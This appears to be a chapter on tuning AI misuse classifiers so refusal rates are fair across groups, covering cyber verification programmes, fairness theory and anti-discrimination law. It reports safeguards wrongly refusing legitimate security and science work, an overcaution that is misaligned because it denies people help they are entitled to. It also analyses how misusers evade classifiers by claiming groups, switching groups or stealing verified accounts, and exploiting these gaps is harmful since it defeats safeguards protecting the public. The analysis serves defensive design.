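The bracket shifts the cutoff according to which group tends to send requests like x. Suppose B sends 10% of all harmless requests but 30% of the harmless ones that look like x. B's share of these requests is then 3 times its usual share, A's is 0.78 times its usual share, and the bracket is the difference, 2.22. If the classifier would otherwise refuse B too often, k₂ is positive, so x has to look more dangerous before the classifier flags it, and requests typical of A get a lower cutoff. The cutoff stays at k₁ for requests that both groups send in their usual proportions.

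If every request revealed its sender's group, this rule would be the same as the one for known groups. If requests revealed nothing about the group, A and B would send the same harmless requests equally often, so any rule would refuse both groups' harmless requests at the same rate and no tilt would be needed. Zeng and colleagues derive the same weighting for their error-minimising operator.

If an operator doesn't know which users are chemists, any adjustment to the cutoff for a request applies to everyone who sends it. To refuse chemists no more often than cooks, the operator has to loosen the cutoff on chemistry questions, including those from poisoners, and tighten it on recipes.

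### What hiding the group can cost

Knowing a user's group never lowers the best achievable detection, because the operator can ignore it. Without that knowledge, detection can be much lower. In the running example, group B sends 10% of the harmless requests and 10% of the harmful ones, and its harmless scores average half a point higher than group A's. Suppose the operator sees only the score.

Any single cutoff refuses B more often than A. Equalizing the rates requires flagging some scores that are more typical of A, which are the low ones. At a 1% budget, the best rule with equal refusal rates flags every score above 2.90 and every score below −2.40, with constants k₁ = 14.1 and k₂ = 17.8. The right-hand side of the rule is zero at a score of −2.40 and negative below it, so the rule flags requests in that range however harmless they look.

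This rule detects 53.9% of misuse, compared with 73.2% for equal refusal rates with known groups and 72.3% for a shared cutoff. About four fifths of the refusals in group A fall on the requests that look safest.

No sensible operator would choose such a rule deliberately, but training a group-blind classifier to equalise false-positive rates could push it in this direction. Capping each group's false-positive rate at 1% avoids the problem. The operator can raise the shared cutoff to 2.83, where B's rate is 1% and A's is 0.24%. This detects more misuse (56.9%) than exact equality does and refuses far fewer people. When groups are known, the cap and exact equality give the same cutoffs.

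A tolerance also helps. If B's rate may exceed A's by one percentage point, the best group-blind rule detects 65.8%. The loss would probably be smaller for a real classifier, because it uses the whole request, and the text gives more information than a single score about which requests are typical of each group.

### Wrong guesses leave a gap

An operator may instead guess each user's group, then apply that group's cutoff. Suppose its guesses are right for 90% of users in each group and its mistakes are unrelated to the score. B sends only 10% of harmless requests, so out of every 1,000, the operator correctly assigns 90 to B and wrongly assigns another 90 from A. Half of the harmless requests it assigns to B therefore come from A.

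If the operator calibrates on the guessed groups, it will set cutoffs of 2.34 for A and 2.65 for B, and each guessed group will have a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. The true groups will not:

| | A's false-positive rate | B's false-positive rate | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cutoff | 0.80% | 2.81% | 72.3% |
| Cutoffs calibrated on guessed groups | 0.92% | 1.77% | 72.7% |
| Cutoffs corrected for wrong guesses | 1.00% | 1.00% | 71.7% |
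| Cutoffs with known groups | 1.00% | 1.00% | 73.2% |

The guesses close a little over half of the original gap. An audit that used the same guesses would find no gap, so the operator needs a sample of users whose true groups it knows.

With such a sample, it can correct for the wrong guesses by moving the cutoffs further apart, to 2.29 and 2.96. The groups' average refusal rates are then equal, but detection is lower than with a shared cutoff. Refusal rates also differ widely within B, where the classifier refuses 0.7% of harmless requests from members it places correctly and 3.7% from those it mistakes for members of A.

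In practice, mistakes in guessing a user's group are unlikely to be independent of the score. Suppose an operator guesses dialect from writing and wrongly puts a dialect speaker in group A because the user writes in standard English. If dialect speakers score higher because of dialect wording, this user's requests score like group A's, and the wrong guess does little harm. A wrong guess does more harm to a chemist whose questions score high but contain nothing else to suggest a profession.

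### Groups that anyone can join

So far we have assumed that each group's share of misuse, h_g, is fixed. If anyone can join a group, misusers can move to whichever one has the lowest detection rate, and overall detection falls towards that rate. Honest users may stay where they are, so the false-positive rates may not change even as detection falls.

In the running example with equal prevalence, the outcomes are:

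| Rule | A's false-positive rate | B's false-positive rate | Detection if nobody switches | Detection if all misuse moves to the weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cutoffs for fixed shares | 0.98% | 1.21% | 73.2% | 59.8% |
| Exact equality | 1.00% | 1.00% | 73.2% | 56.9% |
| One-point gap | 0.90% | 1.90% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Shared cutoff | 0.80% | 2.81% | 72.3% | 72.3% |

Exact equality loses its small advantage over the shared cutoff if about one in 18 of A's misusers switches to B. If they all switch, it detects 15 percentage points less misuse. Misusers gain nothing by switching under the shared cutoff, because it detects 72.3% of misuse in both groups.

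### The worst-case rule

An operator that expects switching can maximise the lowest detection rate in any group, again within its false-positive budget. If detection is higher in A than in B, the operator can move some of the budget from A to B, which raises the lower rate. It should continue until the two are equal. The best worst-case rule therefore satisfies

R_g(f_g) = d in every group, with Σ b_g f_g = α.

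The second condition determines the common detection rate d, and each group's cutoff is then the 1−d quantile of its harmful scores. In the running example, harmful scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the worst-case rule is the shared cutoff.

This rule is harder to calibrate than equal refusal, which needs only the scores of harmless requests. An operator has to know how harmful requests score in every group, including groups where it has seen hardly any misuse.

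The worst-case rule is also the best rule for one particular split of misuse between the groups. For fixed shares, the best cutoffs satisfy h_g L_g/b_g = μ in both groups. At the shared cutoff, the likelihood ratios are 15.3 in A and 5.2 in B, which satisfy this condition if B sends 25% of the misuse. If B's share is lower, the best rule for fixed shares detects a smaller fraction of misuse in B than in A, which attracts misusers to B. If B's share is higher, the rule detects a larger fraction in B, and misusers have a reason to leave B. An operator that re-optimises each month for the previous month's shares may therefore keep sending misuse back and forth between the groups.

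The operator can have both equal refusal and equal detection only if the groups' ROC curves meet at the budget, that is, if R_A(α) = R_B(α). In the running example, detection at a 1% false-positive rate is 75.0% in A and 56.9% in B, so the operator has to choose. Under equal refusal, misusers can move to B, where they are less likely to be caught. Under equal detection, B's honest users are refused 3.5 times as often as A's. Only a classifier that better separates harmful from honest use in B would ease this conflict.

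### Joining a group without changing the request

The conflict should disappear if all of B's scores are half a point too high. Cutoffs of 2.33 for A and 2.83 for B then cancel the shift, and detection is 75.0% in both groups. But this holds only if misusers who join B also score half a point higher.

When a misuser writes in another language, the classifier probably scores the text as it scores other text in that language. But a misuser can claim a profession without changing the question. The misuser's scores then still average 3, as in group A, but are compared with group B's cutoff of 2.83, and detection falls to 56.9%.

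If users can claim any group they like and the claim doesn't change the score, the classifier catches a harmful request only if it would flag that request under every possible claim, which means the score must exceed the loosest cutoff. Under exact equality, A's users would still face the stricter cutoff of 2.33, and of every 100 wrongful refusals, 69 would fall on honest members of A whose scores lie between the two cutoffs. Those 69 refusals would not help catch any misuse once every misuser claimed to be in B.

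Benign users also have a reason to misstate their group. A member of A who claims to belong to B lowers their chance of refusal from 1% to 0.24%. If everyone in A does this, the whole population is classed as B, and recalibrating B's cutoff to a 1% budget brings back the shared cutoff of 2.41. Unchecked claims can still be useful, but only while very few people exploit them.

### What a checked credential changes

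Verification makes it harder for misusers to join a group, and it can also select people who are less likely to misuse the system. Both effects matter for the Neyman-Pearson cutoff because they change h_g/b_g, the group's share of harmful requests divided by its share of harmless ones. When these shares are fixed, the best rule flags a request if L_g(x)·h_g/b_g exceeds μ. If verified users send 2% of harmless requests but only 0.2% of harmful ones, h_g/b_g is 0.1. A request from a verified user then needs a likelihood ratio about ten times as high to be flagged as the same request from someone else.

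Suppose these verified users are security professionals whose harmless requests look suspicious, with scores that average 1.5. Everyone else's harmless scores average 0, and harmful scores average 3 in both groups. At a 1% overall budget:

| Rule | Others' false-positive rate | Verified users' false-positive rate | Detection among others | Detection among verified users | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
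| Shared cutoff | 0.68% | 16.7% | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Best cutoffs | 1.02% | 0.004% | 75.2% | 0.7% | 75.1% |
| Equal refusal | 1.00% | 1.00% | 75.0% | 20.4% | 74.9% |
| Cutoff of 3.5 for verified users | 0.97% | 2.28% | 74.7% | 30.9% | 74.6% |

Under the shared cutoff, verified professionals send 2% of harmless requests but receive a third of the wrongful refusals. Flagging them less often frees false-positive budget that the operator can use to catch more misuse among other users. This gain in detection can justify a looser cutoff for verified professionals even if the operator gives no weight to their convenience. Equal refusal rates are slightly stricter on them than the best rule but catch almost as much misuse.

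The best cutoffs leave nearly all misuse by verified users undetected, so they depend heavily on good verification. If verified accounts produced 6.6% of all misuse instead of 0.2%, overall detection would be no better than with the shared cutoff. This break-even share is 8.6% under equal refusal and 10% with a cutoff of 3.5 for verified users. An operator that isn't sure of its checks should accept slightly lower detection now to keep flagging the most suspicious verified requests.

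### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's default safeguards on hacking are strict enough that many security professionals run into them. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which the safeguards stopped an answer from Claude Opus 5.5 and the older Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer, who writes a German blog on IT security, applied for verification the same day.

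The programme then had a single level of access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three. The company explained that the skills needed to find and fix a vulnerability also help an attacker exploit it, and that its generally available models therefore "block most cyber work". Verified users get what it calls "reduced blocking classifiers". The help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the tiers:

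| Tier | Who qualifies | What it allows | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, and individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether vulnerabilities are real | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms and in-house teams that test their own organisation's defences | Authorised penetration testing and development of exploits and other offensive tools | 75 |
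| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | 25 |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A firm without such proof needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with offensive-security certificates. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government.

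Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval applies only to cybersecurity, so a verified penetration tester still faces the usual safeguards on biology. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some work that a tier allows.

Life scientists have a separate verification programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but has different safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a difference that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The average loss is small, but it could be much larger for someone whose work consists of the blocked tasks.

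### OpenAI's trusted access

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) also describes three levels of access. GPT-5.5 had standard safeguards by default. Vetted defenders in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme faced fewer classifier refusals when using it for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. A limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders of critical infrastructure, also allowed authorised penetration testing.

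OpenAI's examples show where the levels differed. The default model declined to write a demonstration exploit for a published vulnerability, or the system flagged the chat, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote it. When asked to run the exploit against a live target, GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered a defensive check instead, and GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the test. Safeguards for vetted defenders still blocked malicious activity such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

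OpenAI said it did not intend the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5 and had mainly trained it to be more permissive. The programme therefore loosened both the separate classifier and the model's own trained refusals. Lowering the classifier's false-positive rate alone would not have been enough if the model itself had kept refusing.

OpenAI has since reorganised its programmes. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that the Daybreak project now had Blue and Red tiers, and that a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was open only to approved users. In November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to look for flaws attackers could use, confirm them and keep to the limits set by the researcher using it. Security teams apply for it through Daybreak. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused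 AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially limited it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly boost cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

These programmes change which requests count as harmful, as well as moving the cutoff. Asking for an exploit is a prohibited use for the general public but a permitted one for an approved penetration tester, so blocking the tester's request is a false positive. Neither company's announcement gives a false-positive rate for verified users, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction in refusals comes from new permissions and how much from a higher cutoff.

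### Stolen and shared accounts

Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may use it later. A misuser who takes over a verified account gets its loose cutoff, so each stolen account raises the verified group's share of misuse. In the earlier example, that share could rise from 0.2% to 6.6% before the best cutoffs lost their advantage. But the misusers willing to steal an account may be the most dangerous ones. If their requests are more severe than average, the operator should tolerate a smaller share of misuse.

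Both companies therefore attach security conditions to access. For Defense Access, Anthropic currently requires multi-factor authentication and requires API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, to be replaced at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the sign-in method must also resist phishing, and the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required extra account security from individual members who use its most permissive models. Organisations can instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

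Attestation is weaker than inspection because it relies on the organisation to describe its own security correctly. Approval can also cover people who don't need it. On Anthropic's Team plans, it applies to every user in the organisation. Enterprise customers can limit it to particular roles, which keeps the verified group closer to the people whose work justified the looser cutoff.

Approving an honest organisation can also be risky. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for turning applicants down, including the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or that a government compels access to them. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For the cutoff, the company is trying to predict misuse through an account, whoever commits it.

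### Privacy and people without credentials

An operator that sets a looser cutoff for verified users relies more on catching misuse afterwards. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme requires data retention, except for some organisations that already have an exemption, and requires human review of automated safety flags by default. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for access to models without their filters.

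This trade may be worse for security researchers than for most users, because their conversations can contain details of unfixed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's plan to let eligible organisations store their own data does not cover individual researchers, who must also hand over identity documents. Some honest researchers will prefer to keep the stricter cutoff.

Others will have no choice, because Anthropic's programme excludes the free plan and offers individuals only Defense Access. A self-taught penetration tester who works alone cannot apply for the tier that covers penetration testing, however good their record. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricting OpenAI's model to vetted companies gives large vendors a head start and leaves independent maintainers of open-source software to face automated discovery tools. The objection is strongest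 against the most restricted models. Anthropic does admit maintainers to Defense Access, and OpenAI said in May that selected maintainers of critical projects could get conditional access to its Codex Security tool.

Verification can raise the false-positive rate for professionals who remain unverified. Suppose that in the earlier example only half of the security professionals can obtain credentials. Under the best rule, the operator almost stops refusing the verified half and uses the freed false-positive budget to lower the cutoff for everyone else from 2.47 to 2.40. The unverified half sends the same harmless requests as before, but its false-positive rate rises from 16.7% to 18.5%. The operator could prevent this by keeping the old cutoff for unverified users and letting total refusals fall, but it would then catch no more misuse than before.

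An equal-refusal audit would also have to include professionals who could not get verified, since they still face the highest refusal rate. A comparison of verified users with the general public would leave them out.

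## Whether equal false-positive rates are the right goal

So far we have asked how an operator could equalise refusal rates across groups, but researchers have argued since 2016 over whether equal false-positive rates are the right goal. That year ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, examined COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Its makers replied, also correctly, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

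### Why the rate matters to honest users

A person who asks a harmless question has done nothing to deserve a refusal and can't control how much other people misuse the system. A classifier can also stay within an overall budget while placing a heavy burden on a small group, like the chemists in an earlier example, whose harmless requests were 75 times as likely to be refused as other people's.

In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) chose to compare groups by false-positive rate in a Google system that acts against content that breaks a product policy, because a mistaken action hurts the user behind the content. They write that whether the score is calibrated "does not reflect the experience of users".

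*Measuring the right thing* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged most. It argues that pursuing other fairness measures has harmed people by widening gaps in false-positive rates, so equalising those rates very likely raises welfare too. That inference is weak. In the earlier example, the classifier was poor at separating harmful from harmless requests in group B, and equalising the rates raised B's false-positive rate from 0.20% to 1%. If B were the worse-off group, Rawls's principle would favour leaving the rates unequal.

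### Long's objection

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In Long's example, a teacher grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. So 80% of the Bs are right in each section. But the teacher wrongly gave a B to 10% of the papers that deserved an A in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in section 2 (4 of 10).

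Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this error as an A student in section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long argues that members of a group can't complain that a difference in rates is unfair if they have no reason to prefer belonging to another group. Equalising the rates would mean raising grades in section 2 or lowering them in section 1, and Long doesn't see fairness as a reason to do either.

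Long argues that a fair cutoff reflects how bad each kind of error is. If each kind of error is equally bad for everyone, everyone should face the same cutoff on the probability of harm. If a wrongful refusal does more damage to one group, that group should get a higher cutoff, regardless of how much misuse that group produces.

The argument depends on Filbert's paper getting the same grade in either section. An operator breaks this condition if it uses the sender's group to estimate the probability of harm. In an earlier example, groups A and B had identical score distributions, but misuse was more common in B, so the best cutoffs on the raw score were 2.398 for A and 1.948 for B. An honest member of B whose request scores 2.2 gets a refusal but would have got an answer as a member of A, so this person, unlike Filbert, has a reason to prefer the other group.

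Long treats which features a predictor may use as a separate question from whether to equalise false-positive rates. Here they are the same question, because ignoring the group would give A and B the same false-positive rate. Long's argument is therefore much stronger against equalising rates that differ because of what people ask than against removing a penalty for group membership.

The philosopher Brian Hedden also argues that most group measures are not necessary for fair predictions. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) reply that his argument applies only to predictions based on data about a single person. Misuse classifiers learn from many other people's requests, so on this view group measures may still matter for them.

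Long allows that false-positive rates can matter indirectly. A gap between groups may be a sign that the score is miscalibrated. Each further error may also do more harm in a community that already suffers many, which would justify a looser cutoff there. For example, a scientist can work around one refused question a month, but ten a day may make the system useless.

### How prevalence ties the error rates together

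An identity from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the grades. It is the formula that we met in fraud detection, written with the miss rate:

FPR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − miss rate).

As shares of all requests, false positives are (1 − π)·FPR and correct flags are π·(1 − miss rate). By the definition of precision, their ratio equals (1 − precision)/precision, and solving for FPR gives the identity.

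In Long's example, the odds that a paper deserves a B are 1:2 in section 1 and 2:1 in section 2. Both sections have a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%. The formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 10% for section 1 and 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40% for section 2.

Chouldechova concludes that if prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect score with equal precision across groups must have unequal false-positive or miss rates. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, so with similar precision for both groups, the error rates had to differ.

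Conversely, if two groups have equal false-positive and detection rates but different prevalence, their precision must differ. For the hypothetical service, precision was 14% when 1 in 10,000 requests was harmful and 62% when 1 in 1,000 was. If group A has the lower prevalence and group B the higher, honest users are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but a flagged user in A is much more likely to be innocent. An operator that suspends accounts after a flag should therefore require more evidence in A than in B.

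Equalising precision would be a poor remedy. To bring B's precision down to 14% while still detecting at least 80% of its misuse, the operator would have to refuse at least 0.5% of B's harmless requests, ten times as many as before.

### Birthday greetings in the denominator

Bakalar and colleagues, who worked on fairness at Facebook, decided against equalising error rates as a default. One reason is that most posts clearly break no rules. A message such as "Happy birthday!" will never trigger a flag, but it still counts in the denominator of the false-positive rate. A group can therefore have a lower rate just because it sends more greetings.

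Suppose two groups send equal numbers of borderline requests, and the classifier treats these identically:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline harmless requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Plainly harmless requests | 99,000 | 9,000 |
| Borderline requests flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Plainly harmless requests flagged | 0 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Group B's false-positive rate is ten times group A's, although a borderline request has a 5% chance of refusal in either group. To equalise the rates with the same 100 refusals, the operator would have to refuse about 91 of A's requests and 9 of B's. A borderline request from A would then be ten times as likely to be refused as one from B. The rates would also become equal if B's members sent 90,000 more clearly harmless requests.

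### Counting only borderline requests

The natural reply is to leave out the greetings and compare only requests that are about equally hard to judge. Beutel and colleagues tried this on Google's system. Several people rated each item against the policy, and they then compared false-positive rates among items with the same average rating. A model's mistake is easier to excuse on an item that people disagree about.

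Before this adjustment, one group's false-positive rate was 5.3 times everyone else's, and another's was 2.18 times. After it, the ratios for the same model appear to be 2.62 and 1.76. The researchers examined one group and found that a larger share of its items were close to the policy line, which "partially explained" its higher rate. So the objection about easy cases was partly right, but both groups still had more false positives on comparable items.

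The adjustment can hide bias in the ratings. If raters find a dialect suspicious, they will mark harmless messages written in it as borderline, and the classifier's errors on those messages will look excusable. Beutel and colleagues assumed that their raters were unbiased and said they could not easily check this.

The result also depends on what the comparison holds constant. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) warns that a discriminatory system can pass a comparison that adjusts for a good proxy for the group. The biologist and the historian in an earlier example had overall false-positive rates of 47.5% and 0.14%, but both had a rate of 95% on biology questions, so a comparison restricted to those questions would show no gap.

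An operator should measure both rates. The adjusted rate measures whether the classifier treats similar requests alike, and the overall rate measures how much of the service a group can use. A gap in the overall rate may not matter on a social network if it arises because one group posts more greetings, but it matters more for a research assistant, where users ask the questions their jobs require.

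### Leniency towards the group with more misuse

Bakalar and colleagues also object that equalising error rates usually means setting a more lenient cutoff on the probability of harm for the group that breaks the rules more. They call this reasonable only if that group's violations do less damage than other groups' violations, or if wrongful removals harm its members more than they harm others.

In the running example where B sends half of the misuse and 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, the cutoffs for equal refusal rates imply that missing a harmful request is as bad as about 1,500 wrongful refusals if it comes from A, but about 136 if it comes from B. Few operators would defend that difference if they had to state it.

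Equal refusal rates can require a stricter cutoff for the group with more misuse, instead of a looser one, if the score distributions are unusual, or if the false-positive budget is strict and a group's misuse is hard to recognise.

Bakalar and colleagues add that users could game a requirement of equal miss rates. A group could flood a platform with obvious harassment, which the system would catch easily, and so lower its miss rate. The platform would then have to be more lenient with the group's other posts.

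Harmful requests don't affect false-positive rates, so this trick doesn't work when the operator equalizes those rates. The equivalent attack would use harmless requests that look dangerous. At a 0.05% budget, a group that sends a million harmless requests has only 500 above its cutoff. Another 500 such requests could double that number, and the operator would have to raise the group's cutoff to stay within the budget.

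### When the cutoff deters misuse

All these objections take the amount of misuse in each group as given. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, ask what happens if people respond to the cutoff. In their model, a court sees a noisy signal of guilt for each person and punishes those whose signal is high enough. People commit a crime if

TPR − FPR ≤ (gain from crime − value of staying honest)/penalty.

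The left side is the extra risk of punishment that comes from being guilty. A false positive weakens deterrence because it punishes people who stayed honest. The groups may differ in what their members stand to gain or lose, so their crime rates can differ.

To minimise crime, the court should make TPR − FPR as large as possible in every group. It can do this by punishing whenever the signal is at least as probable for a guilty person as for an innocent one (a likelihood ratio of at least 1). If the distribution of signals among guilty people is the same in both groups, and the distribution among innocent people is too, the policy that minimises crime gives both groups the same cutoff on the raw signal, and therefore the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate.

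By contrast, a single cutoff on the probability of guilt would use each group's crime rate as evidence. The rate is informative, but individuals can't change it by behaving well, so using it distorts their incentives. The honest member of B in the earlier example therefore has a practical argument as well as a moral one.

The result does not carry over directly to a misuse classifier with a false-positive budget. In the running example, a likelihood ratio of 1 corresponds to cutoffs of 1.5 for A and 1.75 for B. At these cutoffs, the classifier would refuse 6.7% of A's harmless requests and 10.6% of B's, both far above the 1% budget. B's rate is higher because the classifier separates harmful from harmless requests less well in B.

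Adding a budget to the model changes the condition for the best policy. Let η_g be the rate at which misuse in group g falls as TPR − FPR rises, and suppose that misuse is rare. The best division of the budget then satisfies

η_g × [R_g′(f_g) − 1] = the same constant in every group.

Even if the groups have the same ROC curve, equal refusal rates are best only if the groups respond equally to a small increase in deterrence. If one group responds more, the operator should allocate more of the false-positive budget to that group.

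Jung and colleagues list three conditions for their main result, and misuse classifiers meet them unevenly:

- **People respond rationally to the rule.** A refusal deters weakly, since a misuser can often rephrase and try again. A suspended account is closer to the model's penalty. Refusals also prevent some harm directly, whereas catching someone in the model matters only because it deters crime.
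- **The decision-maker sees signals at the same rate in every group.** This is the easiest condition to meet, because a classifier can score every request. Human review may still cover some customers more than others.
- **Given what a person did, the signal doesn't depend on the group.** The large differences between languages in both false positives and misses suggest that this often fails. It probably fails for professions too, since a chemist's harmless questions look more like misuse than a cook's.

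Groups are also fixed in the model, but some misusers can change language or claim a profession. Jung and colleagues show that when signals are less informative in one group, equal false-positive rates generally no longer minimise crime. They suggest finding out why the signals differ before constraining the classifier.

### Other goals under the same budget

The main alternatives give very different results in the running example, where B sends 10% of the harmless requests and half of the harmful ones. The overall false-positive budget is 1% in every row:

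| Goal | A's false-positive rate | B's false-positive rate | Detection in the worse-detected group | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff on the probability of harm | 0.54% | 5.15% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Equal detection | 0.80% | 2.81% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Cap of 2% in every group | 0.89% | 2.00% | 67.2% | 70.4% |
| Equal refusal | 1.00% | 1.00% | 56.9% | 65.9% |

A single cutoff on the probability of harm catches the most misuse within the false-positive budget and treats no group's misuse more leniently than another's. Bakalar and colleagues check whether groups face the same cutoff by labelling items that score near it and comparing the harmful share in each group, so plainly harmless requests such as greetings don't affect the result. But this check requires labels confirming which requests are misuse. If about 2.9% of requests at the cutoff are harmful, as in the hypothetical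 service, measuring that share to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 labelled requests per group.

Equal detection suits an operator that expects misusers to move between groups. It may also suit an operator that is concerned about victims, if people in each group mostly harm others in the same group.

A cap on each group's false-positive rate protects honest users without requiring any group's rate to rise to match another's. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, recommend such limits, which they call minimum rate constraints. They object to "levelling down", which closes a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. For example, cancer screening could be levelled down by missing more tumours in men without detecting any more in women.

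When Beutel and colleagues replaced a simple model with a more flexible one in Google's system, the second group's false-positive ratio fell from 1.76 to 1.25, but the false-positive rate rose both for that group and for everyone else. Anyone judging the change by the ratio alone would have called it an improvement.

Under a fixed budget, equal refusal need not level down, because raising A's refusals lets the operator recover some of the detection it loses by refusing B less. Equal refusal comes close to levelling down when B's misuse is hard to recognise, and a 2% cap would leave that case unchanged.

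A cap therefore seems the better default for most operators. They would have to choose its level openly. Following Long's point about repeated refusals, they could ask how often the service can refuse an honest member of the group before it stops being useful to that person.

### Better data, appeals and milder responses

Better training can reduce a classifier's errors instead of redistributing them. Bakalar and colleagues mention an IBM face-analysis system that made many errors on dark-skinned women. IBM retrained it on more representative data and reported an almost tenfold reduction in those errors. For the first group in Google's system, the more flexible model lowered both the false-positive rate and the ratio, which fell from 2.62 to 1.44.

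The operator can also reduce the burden of each false positive, for example by sending a flagged question to a slightly weaker model instead of ending the conversation. The equal-refusal constraint counts both responses the same. If rerouting burdens a user a tenth as much as a refusal and stops misuse just as well, the operator can accept ten times as many false positives for the same total burden. But groups with equal flag rates can then bear unequal burdens, because some users need the stronger model more than others.

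Appeals can also change how groups compare. If the operator wrongly refuses 2% of one group's requests and 1% of another's, then reverses half of the first group's refusals on appeal and none of the second's, both groups end up with 1% of requests wrongly refused. The first group still spends more time appealing. People who write fluently in the reviewers' language may also win more often, so the operator should compare success rates between groups. Successful appeals provide labelled harmless requests above the cutoff, which are scarce and useful for calibration, but they come only from people who appealed.

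### What EU and US law allows

In the EU, Directive 2000/43/EC prohibits treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin in services offered to the public, and it makes no general exception for a good purpose. A stricter cutoff for one ethnic group would therefore be hard to defend, even if the aim was to equalise refusals. The directive lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantage, but that permission does not clearly cover a company acting alone.

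A neutral rule can also break the directive if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. This test could apply to a shared cutoff that causes far more refusals for one ethnic group, or to a cutoff based on language, since language often correlates with ethnic origin.

Since 1991, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That rule doesn't cover chatbots, but 42 U.S.C. § 1981 gives people of every race the same right to make contracts and binds private companies. It prohibits only intentional discrimination, so a cutoff that varies by race carries much more legal risk than a shared cutoff with unequal results.

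Closing a gap by refusing everyone more often, known as levelling down, raises a different legal question. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, US courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy for unequal treatment, while its status in EU law is more complicated. Even in the US, levelling down has limits. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that segregating prisoners by race is neutral if it affects all races equally.

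Varying the cutoff by language or profession usually carries less legal risk than varying it by race. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers businesses of every kind, does list primary language among its protected traits. None of these laws lists profession, so a looser cutoff for verified chemists is easier to defend than one for speakers of a particular language. The operator would still have to check that its credential rules don't shut out an ethnic group without good reason.
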